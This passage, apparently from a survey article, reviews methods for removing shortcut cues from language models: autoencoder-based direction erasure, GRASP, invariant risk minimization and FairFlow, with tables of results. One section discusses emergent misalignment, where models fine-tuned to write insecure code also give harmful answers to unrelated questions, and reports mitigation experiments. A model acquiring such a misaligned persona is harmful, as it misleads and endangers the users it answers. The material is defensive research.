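Kiepura and colleagues also chose 32 directions to erase using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with a few of many learned features. Erasing these directions often hid the source or language better than using clusters did. But deleting about 20 directions of greatest variance, which changed the embeddings by a similar amount, usually hid the source or language better still. The autoencoder's advantage over clusters therefore seems to come mostly from removing more of the embedding, not from finding better directions.

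The method assumes that the strongest grouping in the data is the unwanted one, which is dangerous for a classifier. Delbari and Pilehvar found that MNLI pairs form three clusters in fine-tuned BERT, one for each label. Erasing those clusters would remove the information that separates the labels and leave most of the shortcut. Kiepura and colleagues did not study attributes that correlate with the content of interest, as shortcut cues do.

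The tests are fair in one respect, because the label-free methods never used the true source or language for fitting or selection. However, the tests covered only those two attributes. When the fitted maps were applied to six other tasks, erasing a few directions did little harm, while erasing many caused somewhat larger losses in legal search. These results measure how much useful information survives, but don't show whether the embeddings retain other shortcuts.

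### Finding the shortcut in a fine-tuning update

A shortcut may be easier to find in what a model learns than in its training data. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a shortcut. All the training examples seem to come from the same malicious persona, so the model learns the persona along with the task. In earlier experiments, the effect did not appear when the same code was presented as teaching material.

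Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes directions linked to an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Someone must first identify the concept, and deleting a direction can harm performance on the task if the pretrained model used that direction for something legitimate.

GRASP, the newer method, avoids both problems. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update ΔW for each weight matrix:

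1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. For each ΔW, compute the unit vectors u and v for which the matrix uvᵀ captures as much of the update as possible.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the beginning. At each step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already had along uvᵀ, but the second round of fine-tuning adds almost nothing there.

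For this to work, uvᵀ must represent the persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the persona produces much larger gradients because it surprises the pretrained model. They prove that the match between uvᵀ and the persona's direction, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

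1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here m is the size of the task's average gradient, a is the size of the persona's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the task's gradient is a tenth as large as the persona's and covers 25 directions, the bound is 0.96. If the two gradients are equally large and the task covers only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

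The main test used a model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. It also shows the share of coding answers that were insecure, as writing insecure code is the task in this experiment.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
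| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent without changing how closely the model followed the style of the training data. It preserved the task better than either version of CAFT. Its advantage in reducing misalignment over the better version is small, since 0.5 percent of 800 answers is only four.

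A third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70 percent of it leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The quality of financial answers, rated from 0 to 5, was 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. GRASP therefore reduced the damage from this dataset, but the financial answers were still worse than before fine-tuning.

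GRASP used no labels for the unwanted factor, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly fit their assumptions and knew which change in behaviour to measure. They did not report whether the models came to rely more on some other unwanted factor. It is also unclear whether GRASP would work on the cues in NLI, because a persona is present throughout the dataset, whereas the word "not" appears in only some examples and is associated with one label.

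### Cues that vary between environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data divided into environments, such as reviews from different websites. It assumes that the relation between the task features and the label is the same in every environment while the shortcut's strength varies. The usual version minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(wΦ)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1,

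where Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its loss in environment e, and w multiplies all its scores. The penalty is zero only if no environment would benefit from slightly larger or smaller scores.

Suppose a task feature matches the label 80 percent of the time in each of two equally sized environments, while a cue matches it 70 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. In the combined data, both match the label 80 percent of the time, so neither is the better predictor. In a logistic model that uses only the task feature, the best weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in both environments, so the penalty is zero. For the cue, the best weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in one environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. No single weight is best in both, so a model that uses only the cue always has a penalty above zero.

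In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on shortcuts that arise in three ways. In the first, the label determines which word they insert into the text. In the second, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they select examples so that an existing feature tends to agree with the label. They trained a linear classifier on a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and reversed the shortcut in the test data. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM.

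| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM helped in all nine cases, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on data where the shortcut still works as it did in training.

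The method also helped when gender was the shortcut for predicting a person's profession from a biography. For ten pairs of professions, gender matched the stereotype in 99 percent of the biographies in one training environment and 80 percent in the other. On test data where this pattern was reversed, the method raised average accuracy from 43.4 to 78.8 percent. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are similar, accuracy reached only 47.1 percent.

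Actor names, the cue Eshuijs and colleagues had used, were harder to ignore without losing accuracy on unaltered reviews. A strong penalty raised accuracy on film reviews with a misleading name from 57.4 to 67.1 percent but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 percent.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments by varying the same cue that they later reversed. The cue does not appear in the training objective, but the design of the data depends on it. When the cue is equally strong in both environments, IRM cannot distinguish it from a task feature. Dranker, He and Belinkov earlier found that IRM had limited benefits on MNLI when the environments were the dataset's natural genres, and worked better when they were built around a known bias. The crowdworkers' habits probably vary too little between genres for IRM to detect them.

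### Training a model to be undecided

Cheng and Amiri's method, FairFlow, needs no environments. It corrupts training examples so that the correct answer should be impossible to determine: it removes the premise or the hypothesis, shuffles the words, or deletes half of them. It also weakens the model by using only its first two layers or setting 90 percent of the representation to zero. Training adds a loss that pushes the predictions for corrupted examples towards equal probabilities for all labels, while the model still learns the correct labels of intact examples.

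The assumption is that a shortcut often survives corruption that destroys the evidence for the task. Shuffling the words, for example, keeps negation words and word overlap, so the model must learn not to answer confidently from these alone. Shuffled text retains much the same information as the bag-of-words model that Zhou and Bansal used with HEX.

The table shows accuracy after training on MNLI, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with FairFlow. SNLI measures transfer to another dataset.

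| Encoder | MNLI | Stress tests | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% / 84.9% | 55.8% / 63.6% | 60.7% / 68.4% | 80.1% / 81.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% / 88.3% | 75.3% / 77.2% | 66.4% / 70.4% | 81.0% / 81.2% |
| GPT-2 | 80.4% / 82.2% | 54.0% / 55.6% | 52.1% / 56.1% | 75.2% / 76.7% |

FairFlow improved every score, but its stress-test gains were much larger with BERT than with the other two encoders. The paper's introduction reports average gains across all tasks of 10.2 points on stress tests and 3.7 points in transfer, but the averages in its main results rise by 4.6 and 4.1 points.

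FairFlow has been tested more broadly than the other methods in this group. The stress tests include several kinds of distraction, and the standard deviation of accuracy across them fell from 9.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.1 with FairFlow, so the improvement was not confined to one cue. Still, FairFlow's corruptions resemble shortcuts that researchers already knew. The largest gains outside NLI were in recognising paraphrased questions, where the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 47.7 to 56.0 on PAWS. Many PAWS pairs differ mainly in word order, which shuffling destroys.

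Another test used a cue unlike any of the corruptions. The task was to identify relations between genes and physical traits, and the hard examples contained only genes and traits that appeared fewer than five times in training, so a model could not rely on memorising them. The average F1 score rose by 1.4 points on these examples, from 55.2 to 56.6, and by 1.6 points on the ordinary test set.
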